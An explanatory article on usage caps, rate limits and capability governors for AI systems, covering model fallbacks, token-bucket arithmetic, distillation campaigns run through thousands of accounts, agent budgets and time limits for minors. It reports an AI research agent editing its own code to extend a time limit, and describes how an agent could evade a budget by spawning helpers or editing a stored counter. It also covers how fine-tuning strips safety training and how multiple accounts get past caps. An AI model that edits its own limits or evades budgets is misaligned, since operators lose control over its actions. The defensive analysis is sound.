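# Usage caps and capability governors in deployed AI systems, and how they are overridden

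## What usage caps and capability governors are

A usage cap limits how much people may use an AI system, measured in requests, money, running time or hours a day. A capability governor limits how capably the system may act, for example by handing a request to a weaker model or by slowing the chip the model runs on. Both are limiters, meaning that they hold an AI system's use or capability below what it could otherwise be. Companies use caps mainly to share computing capacity among customers and to control spending. They use governors mainly where a model has become good at something that could do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or designing pathogens.

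Most limiters are settings or programs that somebody can change, so how much protection they give depends on who can change them. A chatbot subscriber has much less ability to do so than the company that runs the chatbot, or than a person who has downloaded a model to their own machine.

### A message quota and a switch to a weaker model

The usage cap most people encounter is the message quota. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude language models, gives paying subscribers one allowance for each five-hour period and another for each week. The five-hour period starts with the subscriber's first message, and its allowance resets in full when the period ends. Anthropic tells its government customers that messages use up the allowance in proportion to the work needed to answer them, rather than counting equally, and that long conversations use more because Claude processes the whole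 conversation again with each new message. When either allowance runs out, access pauses until that allowance resets, regardless of the subject of the conversation.

A capability governor acts on the subject of a request, regardless of how many requests the user has sent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable generally available model, in June 2026. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI models, check every request to it and flag those in restricted areas. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the areas: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. A flagged biology request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, and a flagged cybersecurity request goes to the older Opus 4.8.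 When this fallback happens, the user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it.

Some limiters combine a usage cap with a capability governor by switching users to a less capable model once they have used a set amount. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI began switching paid users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

### The five pieces of a limiter

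Every limiter has something it measures, a rule for when to apply the limit, a part that enforces it, a way for someone to lift it, and a record of its operation.

| Piece | Claude's message quota | Fable 5's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Work done for the account over five hours and over a week | Everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results |
| Rule | Has either total reached the plan's allowance? | Does the text fall in a restricted area? |
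| Action | Access pauses | The request goes to a weaker model, or stops |
| Lifting path | The user waits, buys credits or moves to a larger plan | Anthropic retrains the classifier, or admits the user to a programme with fewer limits |
| Record | A usage page with reset times | A notice and a label naming the model that answered |

A limiter can only limit what it measures, so a classifier that looks at each conversation alone will miss an attack spread over many sessions and accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as Anthropic's reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days from Fable 5 onwards.

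Someone has to choose the rule's threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company accepted more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags) to miss fewer dangerous requests. Quota thresholds are often unpublished. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses its exact limits.

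A user can sometimes change the action a rule triggers without changing the rule itself. For example, Fable 5 users can turn off automatic model changes in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and Fable 5 still does not answer it. Similarly, when businesses connect their own software to Claude, their flagged requests stop until they configure a fallback.

Providers usually offer open, commercial ways to get past a quota. OpenAI lets some users who have reached a limit wait, use a saved reset or continue on credits. Getting past a governor more often requires an identity check. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two such verified-access programmes, one for defensive security work and one for life-science research, which give approved applicants versions with fewer limits.

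The record is the easiest part to leave out. When Fable 5 launched, one of its governors was invisible to users. For certain requests about AI development, the model still replied, but Anthropic had deliberately made the reply less effective. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, along with critics' complaint that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic apologised and, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. Users cannot distinguish a poor answer caused by a hidden governor from an ordinary mistake, and they could not notice if the company later removed the governor.

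### Who can reach which piece

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The operator is whoever runs a deployed system and can change its settings. One company is often both, as Anthropic is for its Claude app, and can then access all five pieces. A business or government body that deploys Claude for its own staff is also an operator, but has fewer controls.

Users normally have little control over caps and governors. They choose what to send, can see part of the record, and can pay for a higher limit where one is sold. In Anthropic's service for government customers, an administrator can set and raise the organisation's spending cap, and the organisation's owner can move a person to a larger allowance. Only Anthropic can top up a shared credit balance that has run out. When an organisation hits its spending cap, a worker's messages may fail even though their own usage page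 shows no limit reached.

The same division applies to the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor "developers" (OpenAI's term for its business customers) can override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow it fully.

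Companies can also split the parts of a single limiter between them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic plans to make broadly available in autumn 2026, Anthropic will run the automated detection. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and their own staff will review what the system flags. Banks and hospitals wanted this for confidentiality, and it also lets the monitored organisation hold the record of its own activity.

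A fine-tuner trains a finished model further, which can add or remove behaviour. This training changes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so it can change any limit stored in them, such as trained refusals of certain requests. If the fine-tuning runs on the developer's service, the developer can screen the customer and the training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without that screening or the developer's meters, classifiers and logs.

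Governments usually act on limiters by giving orders to those who control them. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone, a far broader restriction than the controls required. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

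### Four ways a limit ends

Someone with authority may lift a cap. In the week of 10 August 2026, OpenAI stopped limiting the number of text messages on ChatGPT's free plan. Its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists separate limits for images, file uploads and data analysis, along with safeguards against abuse. An administrator who raises a spending cap does the same on a smaller scale.

The operator may replace a limit with a weaker one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through everyday health and educational questions, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic describes this as greater precision, since research with possible weapons uses still falls back. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell from the drop in fallbacks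 alone whether the classifier became more accurate or more permissive. A replacement can also be stricter. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced at the end of June flags more harmless coding requests than the previous one.

Someone who has their own copy of the system may remove the limit altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that harmful fine-tuning can rapidly undo a model's safety training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. A person who has the weights on their own computer doesn't need anyone's permission to do this.

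Lifting, replacing or removing a limiter is an override, because the person doing it has the authority or the access to change the limiter. In a bypass, a user without authority gets past a limiter that is still running. The June export controls followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws and judged the breach minor, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A developer that still runs the model can repair a bypass this way, but it can't restore a limit that someone has removed from their own copy.

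### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early general account of limits that a developer could impose after release. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they argued that testing before release will miss some dangers and that others will appear later, as people find new ways to build on a model. Developers should therefore be able to restrict a model that is already in use. The paper sorts twenty possible measures into five categories:

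- Restrictions on users block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones.
- Limits on access frequency cap the number of prompts, calls to outside software, users or applications.
- Restrictions on capabilities include filtering outputs, withdrawing fine-tuning, limiting autonomy and shortening the context window (the amount of text that a model can take into account at once).
- Restrictions on use cases bar the model from high-stakes applications or from using certain tools.
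- Shutdown runs from taking a model off the market to cutting its power and destroying it.

A usage cap limits how often a system can be used, and a capability governor restricts what it can do. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a usage cap also acts as a governor on autonomous agents, apparently without anyone intending it. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. Agents built on the model, which had been stalling a few minutes into every hour, become practical, and some people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, then lifts it months later.

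O'Brien and colleagues favoured automatic triggers for restrictions where harm would occur before a person could decide what to do, such as when a model is about to output the design of a pathogen, and manual triggers for cases that no threshold covered. They left each company to decide how to divide the authority to impose restrictions, but pointed to Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

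Quotas are routine, even after OpenAI's change to its free plan. The Frontier Model Forum says classifiers, identity checks, tiered access, staged release and restrictions on a model's tools are common among its members or in the wider field. Usage policies prohibit certain applications. Methods for removing a dangerous capability from the model itself are less developed. The Forum still classes targeted "unlearning" as exploratory and warns that modest effort may reverse it.

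Shutdowns are still rare. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. They worried that companies would become less willing to act as more products came to depend on their models. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and Anthropic did so in response to a government order. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do voluntarily with a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products.

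The framework relies on a developer that is able and willing to act. The paper called the framework's restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, because the developer no longer controls access. A developer that does control access may still hesitate, since a restriction can cost it money, damage its reputation, expose it to legal claims and send customers to less careful competitors. *Deployment corrections*, a short summary of the work (O'Brien, 2024), suggested that policymakers could require developers to keep control of access and maintain incident response plans.

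Such a requirement would keep the controls in the developer's hands, and the framework mainly restricts users, customers and attackers. It is much less clear whether a limit can hold against the party that runs the system when that party wants to remove it. That depends largely on whether anyone else controls one of the five pieces.

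## Rate limits, quotas and agent budgets

Businesses usually connect their software to a language model through an API (application programming interface), which sends requests to the provider's computers and returns the answers. A rate limit restricts how much an account may send in a short period, usually a minute, and a quota restricts total use or spending over a longer period, such as a month. Because the provider measures usage and enforces these limits, customers cannot remove them by changing their own software. They can get around them by opening more accounts, and the largest known campaigns to copy AI models have relied on thousands of accounts.

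### The token bucket

Anthropic's API enforces its rate limits with the token bucket, an algorithm that computer networks used long before language models existed. The "tokens" in the name are units of permission. When a provider limits the amount of text a customer can send, one unit of permission stands for one token of text. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each account starts with a full bucket of B tokens, where B is the bucket's capacity.
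2. The bucket refills continuously at a rate r until it again holds B tokens, and then stops filling.
3. When a request arrives, the provider works out how many tokens it needs. If the bucket holds enough, the provider subtracts them and serves the request.
4. If the bucket holds too few, the provider rejects the request, and the customer's software has to try again later.

In any period of length T, the provider can serve an account at most B + rT, because the bucket holds at most B at the start and gains at most rT during the period.

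Suppose B is 30,000 tokens and r is 30,000 tokens a minute. In an hour, one account can get at most 30,000 + (30,000 × 60) = 1,830,000 tokens. If it empties its bucket, it has to wait 20 seconds before it can send a 10,000-token request. With the same limit on each account, k accounts can get k times as many tokens in the hour, so ten can get 18.3 million.

The capacity B limits the size of a burst, while the refill rate r limits long-run use. *Rate limits*, Anthropic's guide for API customers, explains that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. This keeps r the same but makes the bucket much smaller, so software that sends 60 requests at once will get errors even if it sends nothing else that minute.

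The limit also depends on what the provider counts. Anthropic estimates a request's input tokens when the request begins and corrects the estimate as the request runs. For most models, it doesn't count text it has already processed and cached, such as a long document that a customer sends with every question. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, the customer can send 10 million input tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

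### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window is simpler than a token bucket. The provider counts usage from a set starting time and resets the count when the window ends. Anthropic's monthly spending cap works this way, resetting at midnight UTC on the first of the month. A customer with a $500 cap could spend $500 on the last evening of one month and another $500 the next morning.

A rolling window has no reset. At every moment the provider adds up usage over the preceding minute, hour or month, and old usage drops out as it ages. This prevents the double burst around a reset, but the provider has to remember when each request arrived. With a limit of 30,000 tokens a minute, the three methods allow different maximums:

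| Method | In any second | In any minute | In any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one-minute window | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.83 million |
| Rolling one-minute window | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 million |
| Token bucket with B = 30,000 | 30,500 | 60,000 | 1.83 million |

The choice of rate-limiting method hardly matters over an hour. It matters more when a provider has to keep its service running through sudden bursts of usage. Anthropic adds a separate "ramp limit" for these bursts, which lets an account exceed its recent peak usage by only a set amount each minute, even when the account is well below its ordinary rate limit.

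### What providers publish

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, records several providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026. On that date, Anthropic's Tier 1 allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute.

Those tiers are already history. By December 2026 Anthropic had replaced them with Start, Build and Scale, and its standard limits for two of its leading models were as follows:

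| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Opus 5.5, per minute | Fable 5.2, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens | 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 requests, 5 million input tokens | 10,000 requests, 1.5 million input tokens |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens | 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens |

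The Start tier's input allowance for Opus 5.5 is about 67 times the old Tier 1 figure, although the comparison is rough. New organisations may now begin in an Evaluation tier, with lower limits that rise as the account builds a history.

A customer can reach the spending cap long before the rate limit. Under the token-bucket formula, a Start customer could send Opus 5.5 up to 122 million uncached input tokens in an hour. If those tokens cost more than about $4 per million, the customer would reach the $500 monthly cap within that hour.

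Customers move to higher tiers mostly by using the service and paying for it. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically based on usage history and account standing, and customers can ask for higher limits. Organisations on a Custom tier have no monthly spending cap. According to Ansari, OpenAI had six tiers in May, and customers qualified for the five paid ones by spending between $5 and $1,000. Its limits covered requests and tokens per minute and per day, with separate counts for images and audio. Google set quotas for each type of operation, while Amazon's Bedrock service set them by region and model.

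These tiers measure how much business a customer has done with the provider. They are weak evidence of trustworthiness, since a fraudster can also pay $1,000.

### What a cap can and cannot prevent

A cap slows misuse that needs volume, such as copying a model from its answers or running a scam on thousands of people. It also gives the provider time to notice. If the provider takes time D to detect and ban an abusive account, the account can obtain at most B + rD tokens before the ban. With the limit in the worked example, that is about 302 million tokens if detection takes a week and 3.6 million if it takes two hours. Halving the refill rate or the detection time roughly halves this maximum.

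A usage cap cannot prevent an individual harmful answer. Even the smallest allowance in the table includes 100,000 output tokens a minute for Fable 5.2, about as much text as a novel, while instructions for a weapon might fill a few pages. A cap low enough to block those pages would also block almost every legitimate use, so a provider has to judge the content of requests as well as their number.

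Automated misuse can also fit within limits meant for ordinary businesses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That averages 117 messages a minute, or about 3% of the requests that the Start tier now allows for Opus 5.5. Token limits or the spending cap might have stopped a single account sooner, but the operators spread the traffic over many throwaway accounts. Anthropic also found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money, so in such cases the pattern of use may be the best evidence a provider has.

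### Extraction through many accounts

Most of the published evidence on how caps fail concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the practice is disputed when a company covertly distils a competitor's model. This takes a great many answers, so usage caps ought to hinder it more than other kinds of misuse.

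Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

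The campaigns that Anthropic described in September were much larger. It attributed new ones to seven Chinese companies, and counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July alone. Moonshot accounted for over 23 million in the same months. Dividing the published traffic by the number of accounts shows how little each account had to do:

| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
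|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account limited to 50 requests a minute, the lowest rate that Anthropic published in May, could send 72,000 a day. Alibaba's accounts averaged just over 1% of that on their busiest day, so even a request limit ten times stricter would not have restricted the average account. Some accounts were probably much busier than the average, and accounts might reach a token limit before a request limit because Alibaba wanted long programming tasks. But an account limited to 30,000 input tokens a minute could have sent 860 requests a day averaging 50,000 tokens each.

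Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. This can defeat a per-account cap, which assumes that each account belongs to a separate customer. The assumption also fails when resellers put many users behind one account, because the provider cannot tell how much any one of them is using. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. A company can train on them without sending Claude any requests.

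Stolen credentials let an attacker use someone else's allowance. In one case in the September report, criminals stole an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider sees a key belonging to an established customer, possibly with high limits. A spending limit set by the customer would reduce what a thief can use, as would a ramp limit if the account had little recent use.

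All these counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a campaign achieved. The AI newsletter Interconnects judged the effect of the February campaigns "very mixed" and argued that most distillation is fairly benign, with developers using many tokens to clean up data they already have. But Anthropic's research found that a developer could gain significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that is right, slowing extraction may not be enough, because the first part of a campaign could supply much of the benefit.

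### Identity checks and pooled detection

Providers can make large numbers of accounts less useful by making each one harder to open or by banning it sooner. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 to create and has the limit in the worked example. If it lasts a week, its owner pays under 2 cents in account costs per million tokens. If the provider bans it after two hours, this rises to about $1.40. Identity checks raise the cost of opening an account, so caps, checks and fast detection strengthen one another.

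In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Most customers never face an identity check, but Anthropic now requires one from some users outside these groups when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and bans those who fail.

Pooled detection means looking for connections between accounts. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic compares timing, payment methods and technical details to link accounts to one organisation, then tries to act against the whole group. It also shares its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers. Group bans do not always end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was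 using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, says this was measured by the number of tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted. It also gives a false positive rate below 0.1% and says that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

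Usage caps were only a small part of this. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists caps, bans and charges for blocked requests among the measures against persistent abusers, but describes the protection of Claude's reasoning as the main defence, so the published reduction cannot show how much the caps contributed. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. It also notes that Anthropic measured the results itself, on its own platform, and that distillers may have gone to other providers.

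Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on extracting cybersecurity abilities from Fable, and that its staff turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A limit at one provider can move traffic to others unless they have similar limits and the providers share information about who is using their models.

### Rate limits as a tool of governance

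Some researchers want regulators to use rate limits too. Ansari describes them as a "regulatory chokepoint" because changing a quota changes how much AI a customer can use and requires no new infrastructure. All four providers he examined already had quotas. Because quotas are enforced outside the model, they also keep working after a customer fine-tunes it on the provider's service, while trained refusals may not.

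Ansari rated twenty possible governance mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, end user, and someone who fine-tunes a model or builds software around it. Rate limiting received two adequate ratings and four partial ones, and it was the only one of his seven enforcement mechanisms with no inadequate ratings.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because Ansari judged the other six cases not applicable. He assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. He also found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own AI systems. His "currently deployable" label for rate limiting means that providers already use the technology commercially, not that it has been shown to withstand determined evasion.

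The extraction campaigns suggest that "partial" is about right for well-funded users, and perhaps too generous. A regulator's order to halve every account's quota would immediately inconvenience honest customers, but an organisation with thousands of accounts could open more. An order covering each verified organisation would be harder to evade, but it would need reliable identity checks and a way to combine usage across providers.

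The provider is harder to constrain, since it measures usage itself and earns more when customers use more. Outsiders cannot check every limit against published tables, because Anthropic arranges its largest customers' limits privately. Downloaded models run without a provider measuring their use, so a limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the chip. Rate limiting is best suited to supporting identity checks and monitoring at a provider that already wants to prevent misuse.

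### Budgets for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by choosing an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and reading the result before choosing the next. Agents can run for much longer than a person would spend using a chatbot. When Anthropic announced weekly subscription limits in July 2025, it mentioned customers who ran its coding agent around the clock (quoted in Willison, 2025).

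Operators can limit an agent's steps, tokens, spending or running time. Each measure misses something:

- A step limit stops an agent that is going round in circles, but one step may be a short search and another a huge calculation.
- A token limit tracks how much the model reads and writes. It does not include the cost of outside services that the agent uses.
- A spending limit can cover both, provided that every service reports its charges promptly.
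- A time limit stops an agent that has become stuck, but a fast agent can do a great deal before the time runs out.

An agent's token use can grow much faster than its step count because the agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. Fifty steps take 2.55 million tokens and a hundred take 10.1 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Caching lowers the cost of rereading, but a rate limit that excludes cached text will then count only a fraction of what the agent reads.

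Like a user with multiple accounts, an agent can exceed its intended budget by starting helper agents if each helper gets a fresh budget. Ten helpers can then use ten times the intended amount, so they need to draw on one shared total. Anthropic's API applies this principle to workspaces, the subdivisions of a customer's account. A customer can give each workspace its own limit, but the organisation's overall limit still applies even if the workspace limits add up to more.

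The counter also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. An agent that can write files and run programs may be able to change a limit stored in its own code or settings, and it may do so simply because the limit keeps it from finishing its task. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its experimental research agent, after running into a time limit, had tried to extend it by editing its own code.

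A safer arrangement puts the counter on a separate server that checks every request before passing it on. The agent can see its remaining budget but has no password or key to change the total. Maintaining that separation takes some care, because administrators often automate their own work. Anthropic, for example, offers an interface that lets software set a workspace's rate limits. An agent with access to that interface could raise its workspace's limit, but only up to the organisation's overall limit.

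Operators need to check that a limit counts the agent's usage. Anthropic warns that a spending limit on a customer's default workspace may not count or stop usage from Managed Agents, its service for running agents on Anthropic's computers. The organisation's overall spending limit does cover that usage. A customer who set only the workspace limit could wrongly believe that an agent's spending was capped.

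## Time limits that protect users

Some usage caps protect users by limiting how long they spend with a chatbot. These caps count minutes or close the service at certain hours instead of counting tokens, which are a poor measure of time spent. A teenager can spend all evening with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a character and keeps up a continuing relationship, and use fewer tokens than a programmer's agent uses in a few minutes.

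Most of these limits are for minors. A Pew survey published in December 2025 found that nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* describes a growing number of lawsuits from families whose children became attached to chatbots made by Character.AI or OpenAI and then suffered mental health crises or died by suicide. OpenAI disputes the allegations against it.

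### What three providers do

Character.AI, a US company whose users create and talk to AI characters, chose the strictest limit. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chat time to two hours a day at first and then reduce it further (Fortune, 2025). The daily cap lasted less than four weeks before the company replaced it with a capability governor, which let teenagers keep using the site but not have open-ended conversations with characters.

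Teenagers can still make videos and play through guided stories. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists a two-hour daily limit as part of the teenagers' version, so a cap may apply to these features.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users enter this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The version includes reminders to take a break. OpenAI's announcement does not say how much use triggers them, but NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that they appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours. OpenAI does not describe any cut-off for teenagers who carry on after a reminder.

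A parent who has linked their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, which are one or more periods when ChatGPT is unavailable to the teenager. Quiet hours are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parental settings have no daily maximum, so a parent can block ChatGPT from 10 pm but can't limit a teenager to an hour a day.

Anthropic leaves time limits to the user. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes two optional settings for Claude, both in beta. Users choose how much time in a day passes before a reminder appears, and which hours they want to keep free. Anthropic says neither setting "is a hard lock". Users can dismiss the reminder, and they can press "Continue" if they open Claude during quiet hours.

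### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services, such as companion apps, that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not offer such interaction, so they normally do not cover a homework helper.

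Article 18 sets the only fixed duration in the rules. The law firm City-Yuwa translates the article in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and the reminder can appear in the conversation or in a pop-up window. In the full text, this requirement is a separate sentence that covers all users, though Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. Article 18 does not require providers to cut anyone off, although Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that platforms must "limit excessive use".

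Article 14 requires a minors' mode with a time limit setting but doesn't specify how many hours to allow. Providers must also let guardians see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) and applies only if a breach has harmed someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company would probably fear more.

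### Where a time limit can fail

To limit children's time, a provider has to identify the children, connect each child's use to one person, count the time correctly and act when it runs out. A mistake at any of these steps can make the limit useless.

Asking for a date of birth identifies only the children who answer honestly. OpenAI therefore also estimates age from users' behaviour, and its *Introducing parental controls* committed the company to applying teen settings whenever it was unsure. Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It will miss 1 million minors and put 4.5 million adults in the teen version, where they will make up a third of the users. Treating more doubtful cases as minors would mean missing fewer minors but misclassifying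 more adults.

China's rules require "effective measures" to identify minors but don't specify a method. When the draft came out, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find provisions such as the minors' mode extremely difficult to implement.

Even a correct age estimate applies only to one account, and a child may use a relative's account or have more than one. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* says the simplest loophole in ChatGPT's controls is an account that no parent has linked. OpenAI may still recognise the user as a teenager and apply the automatic protections, but the parent's quiet hours have no effect. In November 2025, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute called ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass". OpenAI has since introduced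 age prediction, which addresses part of that criticism.

Counting time across devices is fairly easy when the user signs in to the same account on each. Anthropic's settings, for example, apply on the web, computers and phones. But Anthropic cannot count the hours someone spends on ChatGPT, and a phone that adds up time across all its apps will miss time spent on a school laptop. Chinese guidelines from November 2024 encourage phone makers, apps and app stores to combine their separate minors' modes. Xinhua (2024) described this as guidance, so companies need not follow it.

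The counting period also matters. Suppose a teenager uses ChatGPT for 80 minutes, stops for 100 minutes and repeats this through a 15-hour day. Total use comes to 6 hours and 40 minutes, but no three-hour period contains more than 80 minutes, so the 90-minute reminder never appears. A two-hour daily cap would stop the teenager during the second session. China's reminder counts continuous use, but the rules do not define how long a break must be to restart the count.

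When the time runs out, a provider can show a warning, which the user may ignore, or cut off access. A cut-off is harder to ignore, but it can come at a bad time, for instance while a teenager is describing thoughts of self-harm. The choice also affects who can lift the limit:

| Limit | Child or other user | Parent | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens break reminder | Can apparently carry on | Has no setting for it | Chooses when it appears |
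| ChatGPT quiet hours | Can unlink the accounts | Can change or remove them | Ends them if it decides the user is an adult |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Has to wait until 18 | Can see reports of the child's activity | Sets the policy and judges the user's age |
| Claude's reminders and quiet hours | Can ignore or remove them | Has no role | Offers the settings |
| China's two-hour reminder | Can carry on | Has no role | Must show it by law |

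OpenAI lets teenagers override quiet hours by unlinking their account from a parent's. The parent can't prevent this, but OpenAI notifies them when it happens. A teenager can also bypass quiet hours without permission by switching to a relative's account. The unlinking notice doesn't help when a teenager uses an account the parent doesn't know about.

### China's limits on video games

The best natural experiment on compulsory time limits comes from video games. In November 2019 China limited minors to an hour and a half of online gaming on weekdays, with more on holidays and none between 10 pm and 8 am. Games companies had to enforce these limits whether or not parents asked for them.

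*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared heavy play before and after the change, using anonymised records from Unity, a US company whose software many developers use to build games. Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that the records covered 7.04 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion player profiles in mainland China. Software collected the data automatically, so the results did not depend on children or parents remembering their hours accurately.

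Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that heavy play fell. After the rule took effect, heavy play on an account was about 1.14 times as likely in a given week as before. They had decided in advance to treat a change as practically meaningful only if this figure reached 2.0, so they did not conclude that the rule had increased heavy play.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not separate minors from adults, so a rise in adult play over the same months could have hidden a fall in children's play. The threshold of 2.0 also suits a rule aimed at everyone better than one aimed at a minority. A fall that met the threshold would mean that heavy play halved across all accounts. If minors made up less than half of heavy players, the rule could have stopped every one of them without meeting the threshold.

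There were also far more profiles than people in China, so many players must have had several. Someone who split a long day of gaming between profiles could look like several light players. *No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Mobile Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates* (Zendle and Drachen, 2023) uses data only from mobile gaming, which is one part of the industry. The study is good evidence that the 2019 rule didn't greatly reduce heavy play overall, but much weaker evidence about the rule's effect on children.

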